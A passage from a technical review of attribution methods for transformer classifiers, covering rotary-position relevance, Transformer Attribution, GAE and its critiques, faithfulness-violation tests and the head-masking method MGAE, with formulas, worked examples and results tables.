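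Many newer language models, including the LLaMa family, handle positions inside the attention heads. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix whose angles depend on the token's position, so that the attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat this as another product and give half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation matrix:

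$$R(\text{rotation}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde Q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde K_i).$$

This requires a method that sends relevance through the softmax. Under CP-LRP the queries and keys have no relevance, so none reaches the positions.

Each layer stores its own positional relevance. The method calculates a token's final score by adding the positive relevance of its embedding to the positive relevance of its position in every layer. Bakish and colleagues prove that the rotary rules conserve relevance, but they assume that the underlying LRP method does too. AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax, and ignoring negative values changes the total again, so the final scores don't add up to the logit.

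They tested the method on IMDB with three fine-tuned LLaMa models. They used the same two tests as Ali and colleagues, adding tokens and removing them, but for each test they reported both a recognition score for the correct class and the error in the logits. For LLaMa 2, the method raised the recognition score from 0.779 to 0.796 in the adding test and lowered the error from 7.63 to 6.52. In the removal test, the error fell only from 6.55 to 6.33.

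For the smaller Tiny-LLaMa, Bakish and colleagues claim a 51% reduction in error while adding tokens, but in their table this figure belongs to a variant that uses positional relevance alone. The full method reduces the error from 8.07 to 4.92, or 39%, and is slightly worse than AttnLRP on the error while removing tokens. The variant with positional relevance alone also comes close to AttnLRP on LLaMa 2, with a recognition score of 0.771, so positional relevance carries useful information about which tokens matter.

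The DeiT results are more applicable to BERT because both models add learned position vectors at the input. In tests that removed the least relevant parts of the image first, the accuracy score improved for all three model sizes, by about 4 points on average. In tests that removed the most relevant parts first, the new method was worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the positions. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive sums for each layer, the recognition score on IMDB fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below the 0.779 of plain AttnLRP. Their tables don't include AttnLRP with its own positive-only sum, so part of the gain may come from discarding negative relevance. Negative relevance is needed to show which words count against a sentiment classifier's prediction.

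## GAE: propagating gradient-weighted attention maps

While CP-LRP and AttnLRP need a propagation rule for every type of layer, GAE needs only the attention maps and their gradients. It weights every entry of the maps by its gradient and then combines the layers by attention rollout. GAE developed out of the same researchers' earlier method, Transformer Attribution, which still used LRP.

### Transformer Attribution

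In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) first run LRP from the chosen class down to the attention maps of every layer. They set the starting relevance to 1 rather than to the logit. In linear layers they keep only the positive contributions $z_{ij}$, which amounts to the positive-only rule for a network whose inputs can be negative.

Residual connections need special treatment because large numbers can cancel there. Suppose a residual connection adds 148.4 and −147.4, and the sum of 1 has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 would give the two sides relevances of 148.4 and −147.4. Chefer and colleagues rescale these so that each side's share is proportional to the absolute value of its total relevance, here 0.502 and 0.498. This conserves relevance and keeps the numbers small, but the second side now has positive relevance even though it lowered the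 sum. In the product of attention weights and values, both sides have the same total relevance, so each gets half. AttnLRP later used the same split.

The second step combines the relevance $R_A$ of each attention map with the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=I+\mathbb E_h\big[(\nabla A^{(\ell)}\odot R_A^{(\ell)})^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)} .$$

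The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign sets negative results to zero, and $\mathbb E_h$ is the mean over the heads of a layer. The identity matrix and the product over layers come from attention rollout. The token scores are in the [CLS] row of $C$.

The gradient makes the map specific to a class. In their tests, LRP alone produced much the same map whichever class it explained, as one would expect from a positive-only rule.

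### From Transformer Attribution to GAE

GAE replaces the relevance $R_A$ with the attention map itself:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\mathbb E_h\big[(\nabla A^{(\ell)}\odot A^{(\ell)})^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(\ell)}R .$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, because each token contains only its own information before the first layer. For a classifier that uses only self-attention, such as BERT, this is the whole algorithm:

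```
R = identity(number_of_tokens)
for A in attention_maps:              # first layer to last, all heads
    G = gradient(logit[c], A)
    A_bar = mean_over_heads(clip_at_zero(G * A))
    R = R + A_bar @ R
scores = R[CLS]                       # ignore the special tokens
```

The gradient gives the weighted entries a clear meaning. The output of a head at position $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The chain rule therefore gives

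$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ij}}=(A_{ij}v_j)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i},$$

which is Gradient×Input for whatever position $i$ receives from position $j$. For "not" and "bad" in the earlier attention head, the weighted entries are 1.2 and −0.4 if the derivative in the direction of the positive logit is 1. Unlike rollout, GAE thus takes account of the value vectors.

A model with two layers and the tokens [CLS], a and b shows how the scores build up. Suppose the weighted map of the first layer is

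$$\bar A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0\\0&0.1&0.3\\0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After this layer, $R=I+\bar A^{(1)}$ has the rows (1.1, 0.2, 0), (0, 1.1, 0.3) and (0, 0, 1.1). In the second layer only the [CLS] row matters, because the classifier reads nothing else. If this row is (0, 0.5, 0.1), the final [CLS] row is

$$(1.1,\,0.2,\,0)+0.5\,(0,\,1.1,\,0.3)+0.1\,(0,\,0,\,1.1)=(1.1,\,0.75,\,0.26).$$

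Token a scores 0.75 and token b scores 0.26. Of b's score, $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ came through a, because a attended to b in the first layer and [CLS] attended to a in the second. The other $0.1\times1.1=0.11$ came from [CLS] attending directly to b.

### Models with two kinds of input

Some transformers combine two sequences through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other. LXMERT, which is used to answer questions about images, has cross-attention between words and image regions. In encoder-decoder models, such as those used for translation, the decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's representation of the input.

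Transformer Attribution has no rule for cross-attention, but GAE does. GAE is also easier to apply because it leaves out LRP, which requires custom code for every layer of every new architecture. It uses attention maps and gradients instead, which are available from any deep-learning library. LRP can still be used with cross-attention, since GAE worked about equally well on LXMERT when Chefer and colleagues put the LRP step back.

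For two sequences $s$ and $q$, GAE keeps four matrices. $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ track relevance within a sequence and start as identity matrices, while $R^{sq}$ and $R^{qs}$ track relevance between the sequences and start at zero. Self-attention in $s$ updates $R^{ss}$ as before and $R^{sq}$ in the same way, because any information from $q$ that the tokens of $s$ already contain gets mixed too. When $s$ attends to $q$, the rules are

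$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^\top\bar A\,\bar R^{qq},\qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A\,R^{qs}.$$

The bars on $\bar R^{ss}$ and $\bar R^{qq}$ denote a normalisation. Weighting by gradients usually makes the entries small, so the identity matrix would outweigh the contributions from each token's context. GAE therefore subtracts the identity, scales each row to sum to 1, and adds the identity again. For example, the first row (1.02, 0.01, 0.01) becomes (1.5, 0.25, 0.25). The image scores for LXMERT are in the [CLS] row of the text-to-image matrix. For an encoder-decoder, each row of the matrix linking the encoder and decoder explains one output.

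Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, argue that this normalisation is unjustified and adds noise. They tested it on DETR, an object detector, using an automatic brightness threshold to turn the maps into object outlines. GAE had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 11.6 for their version without the normalisation. When they lowered the threshold to 0.3 times its value, GAE scored 7.1 and their version 8.9. They chose the lower threshold because its outlines looked most like the original heatmaps, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the benchmark depends on the threshold than that the normalisation is wrong. The dispute doesn't affect BERT, which has no cross-attention.

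### The experiments of 2021

Both papers appeared at computer vision conferences in 2021, and most of their experiments are on images. The table shows the area under the model's accuracy curve, in per cent, for perturbation tests on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the last two. "Partial LRP", which follows Voita and colleagues, uses only the relevance of the last attention layer. Grad-CAM, an older method for image networks, weights the last attention map by its gradients.

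| Method | Least relevant first: predicted class | Least relevant first: true class | Most relevant first: predicted class | Most relevant first: true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | – | 23.99 | – |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | – | 20.05 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
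| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |
| GAE | 54.61 | 55.67 | 17.32 | 16.72 |

Transformer Attribution and GAE improve when they explain the true class instead of the predicted one, while both versions of LRP barely change. This supports the claim that the gradient makes the maps class-specific. GAE does slightly better than Transformer Attribution in one test and slightly worse in the other.

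Chefer and colleagues also compared Transformer Attribution's maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 pictures. The overlap (intersection over union) was 62.0%, compared with 57.9% for partial LRP and 55.4% for rollout. Using only the last layer gave 59.9%, while using a single layer near the input gave 39.1%. Most of the useful information therefore came from what [CLS] attended to in the last layer.

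Their only test on a text classifier used BERT and the film reviews from the ERASER benchmark. They compared the 10 to 80 highest-ranked tokens with the annotators' rationales. Transformer Attribution had the highest token F1 at every cut-off, ahead of rollout, raw attention, Grad-CAM and both versions of LRP. However, this comparison tests only plausibility and doesn't include Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients.

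GAE's own paper has no text-only classifier. The nearest evidence is LXMERT, for which Chefer and colleagues removed either words or image regions in 10,000 questions about pictures:

| Method | Words: least relevant first | Words: most relevant first | Image: least relevant first | Image: most relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 32.05 | 39.29 | 58.64 | 57.23 |
| Raw attention | 38.32 | 32.56 | 61.34 | 54.17 |
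| Partial LRP | 45.15 | 24.22 | 60.90 | 52.82 |
| Transformer Attribution | 48.24 | 21.68 | 61.46 | 52.75 |
| GAE with LRP | 48.25 | 21.68 | 62.41 | 51.10 |
| GAE | 48.70 | 21.61 | 63.24 | 51.10 |

For words, where self-attention dominates, GAE and Transformer Attribution are almost equal. The new cross-attention rules bring a small gain on the image regions and a much larger one on DETR, where average precision rose from 7.2 to 13.1. (For DETR the researchers counted an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, and left out small objects.)

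Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary. Their results support this for the version of LRP they used, which relied on positive contributions and did poorly by itself. The results don't show that GAE would match the later AttnLRP or CP-LRP, and CP-LRP beat GAE in Ali and colleagues' tests.

### What clipping hides

Both methods set negative entries to zero before averaging over heads. Suppose "bad" has a weighted entry of −0.4 in one head, as in the example above, and +0.2 in another. Clipping changes these to 0 and +0.2, which average to +0.1, while the average without clipping is −0.1. The two heads together lower the logit, but under GAE "bad" appears to support the class.

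GAE assigns zero to a token that lowers the logit in every head, just as it does to a token that has no effect, so it can't show which words in a mixed review count against the prediction. A user can run it again for the opposite class, but the second map has its own scale, and subtracting one clipped map from the other doesn't produce the same result as a single signed map.

Chefer and colleagues give little reason for clipping beyond its similarity to positive relevance. *Grad-SAM* (2022) gives a more specific argument for a related method, which sums gradient-weighted attention over whole rows of the map. Most attention entries in a row are close to zero but have negative gradients, and together their products can cancel the few large positive ones. For example, a hundred products of −0.001 would cancel one of 0.1. This argument is weaker for GAE, which averages each entry over the attention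 heads, so only 12 values can cancel one another in the smaller version of BERT.

Clipping also keeps rollout from turning two pieces of negative evidence into positive evidence, a problem that neither paper discusses. Suppose the entry from [CLS] to a is −0.3 and the entry from a to b in the layer below is −0.2. Each entry separately estimates an effect on the final logit. Without clipping, rollout would multiply them and add +0.06 to b's score.

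### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that the usual perturbation tests don't check the sign of an attribution. Their test takes the token with the largest absolute score and counts a violation if this score and the token's leave-one-out score have opposite signs. For example, it is a violation if an explainer gives "bad" the highest positive score but removing "bad" raises the probability. Liu and colleagues removed tokens in three ways (deleting them, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a mask) and averaged the results.

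The table shows part of their results for transformers, which call GAE "GenAtt" and Transformer Attribution "TransAtt". Lower is better except for comprehensiveness.

| Method | Violation rate | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.501 | 0.159 | 0.090 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.190 | 0.073 |
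| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.265 | 0.123 | 0.194 |
| GAE | 0.212 | 0.093 | 0.318 |

GAE did best, but in about one case in five the token it ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class. The transformers were LXMERT and VisualBERT, which answered questions about pictures, so the rates may differ for a sentiment classifier.

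GAE can win a test of signs without producing negative scores because the test uses only the top token, and GAE passes whenever that token supports the prediction. It could assign zero to every word that counts against the class and still have no violations. A low violation rate therefore shows that GAE is fairly good at finding a supporting token, but it does not measure the evidence that clipping removes.

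Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the gradient helps. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%, and attention times gradient had 2%. Keeping only the sign of the gradient gave 16%, and keeping only its size gave 15%. They emphasise the importance of the sign, but on these numbers the size matters about as much. They didn't test clipped gradients in this comparison, so it doesn't show how clipping affects the violation rate.

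### Later work with signed scores

Two later explainers for image models, Iterated Integrated Attributions and Deep Integrated Explanations (both 2023), use a version without the clip under the name "gradient rollout".

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared clipped, unclipped and absolute gradients on ViT. In images with two kinds of object, such as a zebra and an elephant, the unclipped version gave the target animal positive scores and the other animal negative ones. GAE often gave the other animal some positive relevance. With absolute gradients, the maps highlighted both animals without distinguishing between the classes.

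In pictures with only one kind of object, however, the unclipped maps were poor and failed to cover the object. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a competing class: all 1,000 classes rely on the same region, and the other 999 together determine the direction of the negative gradients. They get better maps by supplying a second class, for example by explaining the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. They report the same for LXMERT in their paper on cross-attention. For the question "is there a zebra?", the logit for "yes" gave an unclear map, but the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits gave positive scores to the zebra and negative scores to an elephant.

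A sentiment classifier has an obvious second class, so unclipped scores might work for explaining the difference between its positive and negative logits, but these experiments don't test that. Cui and colleagues found the word scores for LXMERT hard to judge by eye because they mix grammar with meaning. They inferred from the quality of the image maps that the word scores were better too. Multiplying negative entries remains a problem whichever output the user explains.

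### Whether GAE is relevance propagation

Chefer and colleagues describe the entries of $R$ as relevance and the updates as propagation rules. The procedure resembles LRP if we calculate the same matrix product from the output down. In the example, [CLS] starts with a score of 1. The residual connection preserves this score, and the attention map adds 0.5 for a and 0.1 for b, so the total rises from 1 to 1.6. After the first layer, the total is $1.1+0.75+0.26=2.11$.

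GAE copies the score of 1 along the residual connection and then adds more through attention, so the total is not conserved, whereas LRP would have divided the 1 among the inputs. The scores of a and b sum to 1.01, which is unrelated to the logit. GAE can rank tokens, but a score of 0.26 doesn't mean that b contributed 0.26 to the output, and scores from two different texts are hard to compare.

GAE also has no step for the feed-forward blocks or LayerNorm. It accounts for them only through its gradients, which pass through these layers on the way back from the logit. The product of maps still treats position a after the first layer as a simple mixture of tokens, regardless of what the feed-forward block did to it. GAE is therefore more accurately described as gradient-weighted rollout than as relevance propagation.

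### The critique by Cui and Fan

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, a preprint from September, question the multiplication over layers. They begin by showing that GAE's updates are equivalent to rollout with weighted maps. For three layers,

$$R=(I+\bar A_3)(I+\bar A_2)(I+\bar A_1)=I+\sum_\ell\bar A_\ell+\big(\bar A_3\bar A_2+\bar A_3\bar A_1+\bar A_2\bar A_1\big)+\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar A_1 .$$

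Cui and Fan built a toy model to find out what an entry in a gradient-weighted attention map means. The model has three tokens, one of them [CLS], and three single-head attention layers with residual connections. It has no value matrices, feed-forward blocks or LayerNorm, and its attention maps are fixed numbers. Its output is the sum of the final [CLS] vector, 0.0955. Adding the identity to each attention map, multiplying by the unclipped gradient and summing all entries gives exactly 0.0955 at every layer. Cui and Fan conclude that a weighted entry is a contribution to the output.

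Multiplying attention weights along a route makes sense because they are proportions, but multiplying contributions doesn't. Cui and Fan illustrate the problem with a model that predicts a length in metres. The gradient-weighted entries are in metres, products of two entries are in square metres, and products of three are in cubic metres, but GAE adds them all together.

The objection holds even though logits have no units. In the example with tokens a and b, single entries contribute 0.7 to a and 0.1 to b, and products of two entries contribute 0.05 and 0.16. If we multiply all the classifier's logits by 10, the attention maps and the predicted class stay the same, but the gradients, and therefore the single entries, grow by a factor of 10, while products of two entries grow by a factor of 100. The scores change from 0.75 to $7+5=12$ for a and from 0.26 to $1+16=17$ for b, so b now ranks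 above a.

The toy model shows a similar effect. Its attention maps are fixed, so we can calculate the exact contributions of the two ordinary tokens: 0.0439 and 0.0516, or 46% and 54% of the output. GAE gives them 49% and 51%, which is close. When Cui and Fan multiply all inputs by 10,000, the exact shares stay the same, but GAE's shares change to 36% and 64% because the products of several entries now dominate.

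They argue that GAE works in practice because the products of the weighted attention maps are usually negligible. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the entries of ViT's weighted maps averaged 0.00002, and only 1,066 out of 2.3 billion reached 0.1. Adding the weighted maps without multiplying them gave almost the same results as GAE in a perturbation test.

If this is right, GAE does little to track how information moves between tokens across layers, which was the purpose of rollout. A token's score is then roughly the sum, over all layers, of the gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] directly to that token's position. If the entries in the example were 1,000 times smaller, b's direct score would be about 0.0001, and the route through a would add only 0.00000015. When "film" absorbs information from "bad" and [CLS] later attends to "film", GAE assigns nearly all the relevance to "film".

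An older result from the GAE paper agrees with the new analysis. Chefer and colleagues tried a variant that keeps only the product of all the layers' weighted maps and discards the shorter terms. For the words in LXMERT, the area was 41.72 whether they removed the most or the least relevant words first, so the variant's ranking did not distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones.

### How far the toy model goes

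The expansion of the product is algebra, so it holds for every model, as does the dependence on scale that follows from it. The weighted entries are contributions that sum to the output only when the network is linear and has no biases, as in the toy model. GAE also differs from the toy calculation because it clips the entries and does not weight the identity.

BERT departs from it further, because Gradient×Input sums to almost zero over the inputs to the LayerNorm after each residual connection. Apart from biases, the weighted entries for attention and the residual connection therefore add up to about zero instead of the logit. They are still first-order estimates of how the logit depends on each connection, but they aren't shares of the logit.

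It is also uncertain whether the products are negligible in a text classifier. An image in ViT has 197 tokens, so each map has 38,809 entries, while "not a bad film" has six tokens, including two special ones, so each map has only 36. Each entry may be larger when fewer share the effect. In LXMERT, which handles short questions and few image regions, the average entry was about nine times as large as in ViT, but still only 0.00018. Cui and Fan didn't test BERT, but anyone can check by comparing GAE's ranking with that of the summed maps.

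They also criticise GAE for using only the gradient at the actual input, which can miss a token's effect where the function is flat. They propose a replacement, Cumulative Asset Holdings, which calculates Integrated Gradients for each token's vector at the input of every attention layer and adds up the results. They judge it only by how closely the Integrated Gradients scores sum to the change in output, because they regard perturbation tests and comparisons with human judgement as flawed. But a correct total doesn't show that it is divided correctly among the tokens, and they offer no other evidence that the new scores are better than GAE's.

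### The case for GAE

GAE is easy to implement correctly. It needs the attention maps, one set of gradients and a few lines of matrix arithmetic. It requires no changes to LayerNorm or the activation function, so it avoids the silent errors that can spoil an LRP implementation. The same code works for most BERT-type classifiers, and the cross-attention rules extend GAE to models that may not have LRP rules.

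GAE also produces class-specific maps, and it performed best among the methods that Liu and colleagues tested on transformers. These are good reasons to try it for identifying which words supported a prediction.

GAE is also widely used. Cui and Fan count 289 publications that cite it in Web of Science as of August 2026, with applications including finding prostate cancer in ultrasound images, detecting depression from speech and predicting crop yields. Wide use makes results easier to compare, and other users have probably found the obvious programming errors. But popularity isn't evidence of faithfulness, since most users choose an explainer because it is available and its maps look reasonable.

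## MGAE: keeping only the important attention heads

GAE averages each gradient-weighted attention entry over all the heads in a layer, whereas MGAE first discards the heads classed as unimportant. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) proposed MGAE in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* because they suspected that relevance flowing through unimportant heads distorts the token scores. They count a head as important if it follows a grammatical relation or mostly attends to a fixed relative position, such as the previous word. MGAE did slightly better than GAE in their perturbation tests, but on two of the five classification datasets, choosing heads at random produced most of the gain.

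### How the method chooses heads

Voita and colleagues identified the two kinds of head in a translation model. To find them in a classifier, MGAE runs the fine-tuned model over a dataset and records which token gets each head's highest attention weight. This requires no class labels or human rationales, but it does require a grammatical analysis of the texts, which in practice means using a parser.

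MGAE uses four grammatical relations: nominal subject, direct object, adjectival modifier ("bad" for "film") and adverbial modifier. Song and colleagues chose them because they are frequent and carry the core of a sentence. They left out relations such as expletives (the "it" in "it rains"), partly because explanations based on these could confuse people. That reason concerns how plausible the explanations seem to people, and it isn't evidence that the model ignores such relations.

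For head $m$ in block $b$, the syntactic part of the mask is

$$M_{\text{synt}}^{(b,m)}=\sum_{k}\mathbb 1\big[\alpha_k^{(b,m)}>\max(\lambda_k)+0.1\big].$$

Here $\alpha_k^{(b,m)}$ is how often the head gives its highest weight to a token in relation $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the distribution of that relation over relative positions. Suppose 60% of adjectival modifiers stand directly before their noun. A head could then find 60% of them just by looking one word back, so the threshold is 0.7, and a head that finds 75% qualifies. (If the figure were above 90%, the threshold would exceed 1 and no head could qualify for that relation.)

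The positional part has a simpler test:

$$M_{\text{pos}}^{(b,m)}=\sum_{i}\mathbb 1\big[\alpha_i^{(b,m)}>0.8\big],$$

where $\alpha_i^{(b,m)}$ is how often the head gives its highest weight to relative position $i$. A head that picks the previous token 85% of the time qualifies.

The full mask is $M=M_{\text{synt}}+M_{\text{pos}}$, with one entry for each of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT. As written, the sums give a weight of 2 to a head that qualifies twice, but the paper's description of its experiments implies a mask of zeros and ones. MGAE applies the same mask to every text in the dataset and every class.

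Song and colleagues found positional heads mainly in BERT's early blocks and syntactic heads mainly in its later ones. Only a few heads qualified on IMDB and Yelp, whose reviews are long.

### From the mask to token scores

MGAE runs LRP downwards in the same way as Transformer Attribution, but at each attention block it divides the relevance into three parts,

$$R=R_{\text{synt}}+R_{\text{pos}}+R_{\text{others}},$$

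and discards the last. If $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above and $\mathcal G$ is the propagation rule, the block passes on $\mathcal G(X,Y,M^{(b)}R')$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the two inputs of the operation. MGAE then rescales the two remaining parts to make up for the loss, and combines the blocks by rollout:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb E_h\big[\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot(R_{\text{synt}}^{(b)}+R_{\text{pos}}^{(b)})\big)^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}.$$

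Without the mask and the rescaling that follows it, this is Transformer Attribution. The mask doesn't apply to the gradients $\nabla A$, which still depend on the whole network, including the discarded heads.

The paper gives this normalisation for the syntactic part, and the same one for the positional part:

$$R_{\text{synt}}\leftarrow R_{\text{synt}}\cdot\frac{|\sum R_{\text{synt}}|}{|\sum R|}\cdot\frac{\sum R'_{\text{synt}}}{\sum R_{\text{synt}}}.$$

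This example uses the attention entry from [CLS] to "not" in a block with three heads. Head 1 is syntactic, head 2 is positional and head 3 is neither. Their relevances for this entry are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and their gradients are 1, 2 and 4. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the rest of each map has no relevance and that the propagation step conserves relevance within each head.

With all three heads, the entry is $(0.3\times1+0.1\times2+0.2\times4)/3=0.433$. Masking head 3 reduces it to $0.5/3=0.167$ and leaves only 0.4 of the 0.6 relevance.

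The normalisation should restore the missing 0.2, but the printed formula doesn't. For head 1, the first fraction is $0.3/0.4=0.75$ and the second is $0.3/0.3=1$, so its relevance falls to 0.225. Head 2 falls to 0.025, and the total is now 0.25. Song and colleagues write that the two parts add up to all the relevance from above. This is true if the second fraction's numerator is the whole incoming relevance, 0.6, for both parts. Chefer and colleagues use that form in Transformer Attribution, so the subscript in the printed formula is probably a mistake. With 0.6 in the numerator, head 1 gets $0.75\times0.6=0.45$ and head 2 gets 0.15.

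| Calculation | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Total relevance | Entry after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.433 |
| Head 3 masked, no normalisation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.167 |
| Head 3 masked, formula as printed | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.092 |
| Head 3 masked, total restored | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Even with the total restored, the entry is much smaller than before, because head 3 had the largest gradient. Whether "not" drops in the ranking depends on how much of the other tokens' relevance also came from head 3.

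### Where the name comes from

The method appears as "Ours" in the original paper's tables. Its code is called Mask-LRP, and the conference version by Song and colleagues links to a repository named MLRP. The name MGAE comes from Mihaila, who lists "Mask-LRP (MGAE)" without expanding the abbreviation, which presumably stands for "masked GAE". Mihaila describes the method as an extension of the LRP framework and elsewhere places it after Transformer Attribution and GAE in a line of refinements.

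The published formulas tie MGAE more closely to LRP than to GAE. MGAE multiplies gradients by relevance, as Transformer Attribution does, while GAE multiplies them by attention. Chefer and colleagues point out that this is the only difference between Transformer Attribution and GAE in a model with only self-attention, such as BERT. MGAE with a mask that keeps every head should therefore be the same as Transformer Attribution.

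Song and colleagues nevertheless write that such a mask turns MGAE into GAE. Either their code uses attention maps where the paper uses relevance, or their "GAE" baseline is really Transformer Attribution, or they treat the two as interchangeable because they perform similarly. The paper doesn't make clear which is true, and its results have no separate row for Transformer Attribution.

Mihaila's description also wrongly gives syntactic and positional heads as examples of the uninformative heads that MGAE masks. MGAE keeps these heads, so the error matters to anyone implementing the method.

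### The original experiments

Song and colleagues tested classification with public BERT models fine-tuned on five datasets. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. They used only the duplicate pairs from QQP, because questions that aren't duplicates usually still aren't when words are missing.

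Their main measure, AOPC, is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-ranked tokens, so higher is better. A second measure, LOdds, is the change on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better. The table shows AOPC for MGAE, a random mask that keeps the same number of heads, and six of the eight other baselines. AttCAT combines attention weights with the gradients of the tokens.

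| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.376 | 0.135 | 0.447 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.137 | 0.437 |
| LRP | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.438 |
| Partial LRP | 0.396 | 0.370 | 0.401 | 0.136 | 0.445 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.340 | 0.397 | 0.138 | 0.447 |
| GAE | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.404 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| Random mask | 0.432 ± 0.005 | 0.387 ± 0.004 | 0.426 ± 0.005 | 0.142 ± 0.002 | 0.448 ± 0.001 |
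| MGAE | 0.438 | 0.392 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.451 |

MGAE has the best AOPC on every dataset, but its lead over GAE ranges from 7.4% on Yelp to only 0.9% on QQP, where all the methods score about the same. MGAE is not always best on LOdds; on Yelp, AttCAT scores −2.034 and MGAE scores −1.898.

The paper's largest improvement, 33%, is for question answering on two versions of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short texts. Song and colleagues used BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa and checked whether the 20 highest-ranked tokens matched the answer. The comparison doesn't include GAE or a random mask, so it can't show that choosing the right heads caused the improvement.

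Song and colleagues also compare the methods on one randomly chosen positive review from SST-2. Compared with the attention-based methods, MGAE gives more weight to "charming" and less to "affecting", which they call less crucial. It also highlights "journey", which LRP and GAE miss. The example is weak support for MGAE, because "affecting" is praise in a film review and "journey" on its own is not.

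### What the ablations show about the premise

The most informative comparison is between MGAE and the random mask. On SST-2, MGAE improves AOPC over GAE by 0.015, while the random mask improves it by 0.009. On Yelp, the improvements are 0.030 and 0.022. The choice of heads matters more on the other three datasets, and on MNLI the random mask does slightly worse than GAE. On the three review datasets, MGAE's lead over the random mask is only slightly larger than the margin given for the random mask.

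Song and colleagues argue that the random mask beats GAE because it lets through less irrelevant information. But a random mask discards important and unimportant heads at the same rate, so on average their proportions stay the same. Something else must explain the gain, possibly the use of LRP relevance instead of attention, the normalisation, or an advantage of using fewer heads of any kind. Including Transformer Attribution as a baseline would have helped to separate these explanations.

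In a more direct test of the premise, Song and colleagues started from the MGAE mask on SST-2 and switched a random 10% to 100% of the discarded heads back on. The results worsened as they restored more heads, ending at about the level of GAE. All the important heads stayed on throughout, so the added heads evidently did harm. However, each step also increased the number of heads, and the random mask suggests that using fewer heads helps by itself.

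Finally, they tested each part of the mask on its own. On SST-2, AOPC was 0.438 with only the syntactic heads, 0.437 with only the positional heads and 0.438 with both. On QQP, the values were 0.450, 0.449 and 0.451, respectively. With only the positional heads, LOdds was the same as with the random mask on both datasets.

Song and colleagues suggest that using one part of the mask leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged and that the other part only adds detail. If so, their tests can't show whether the detail is correct, because they remove tokens in ranked order and so depend only on the ranking. A mask that rarely changes the ranking would also fit Mihaila's later results, in which GAE and MGAE have identical F1 scores.

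### Heads that carry the decision without a grammatical role

A head can affect the prediction without following one of the four relations or a fixed position. For example, the rare-word head in Voita and colleagues' translation model would fail both of MGAE's tests. MGAE may also miss negation, because some parsers treat it as a separate relation, and with those parsers a head that links "not" to "bad" wouldn't count as syntactic.

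The [CLS] token makes this problem worse. MGAE selects heads by how words attend to other words, but a classifier's token scores come from the [CLS] row, and [CLS] has no grammatical relations. Suppose in one head each noun attends to its adjective, while [CLS] attends to the separator. In another head, [CLS] attends to the words of praise, but the other tokens show no clear pattern. MGAE would keep the first head and discard the second. If Cui and Fan are right that multiplying the maps adds almost nothing to direct attention from [CLS], the discarded head may matter much more to the scores than the one MGAE keeps.

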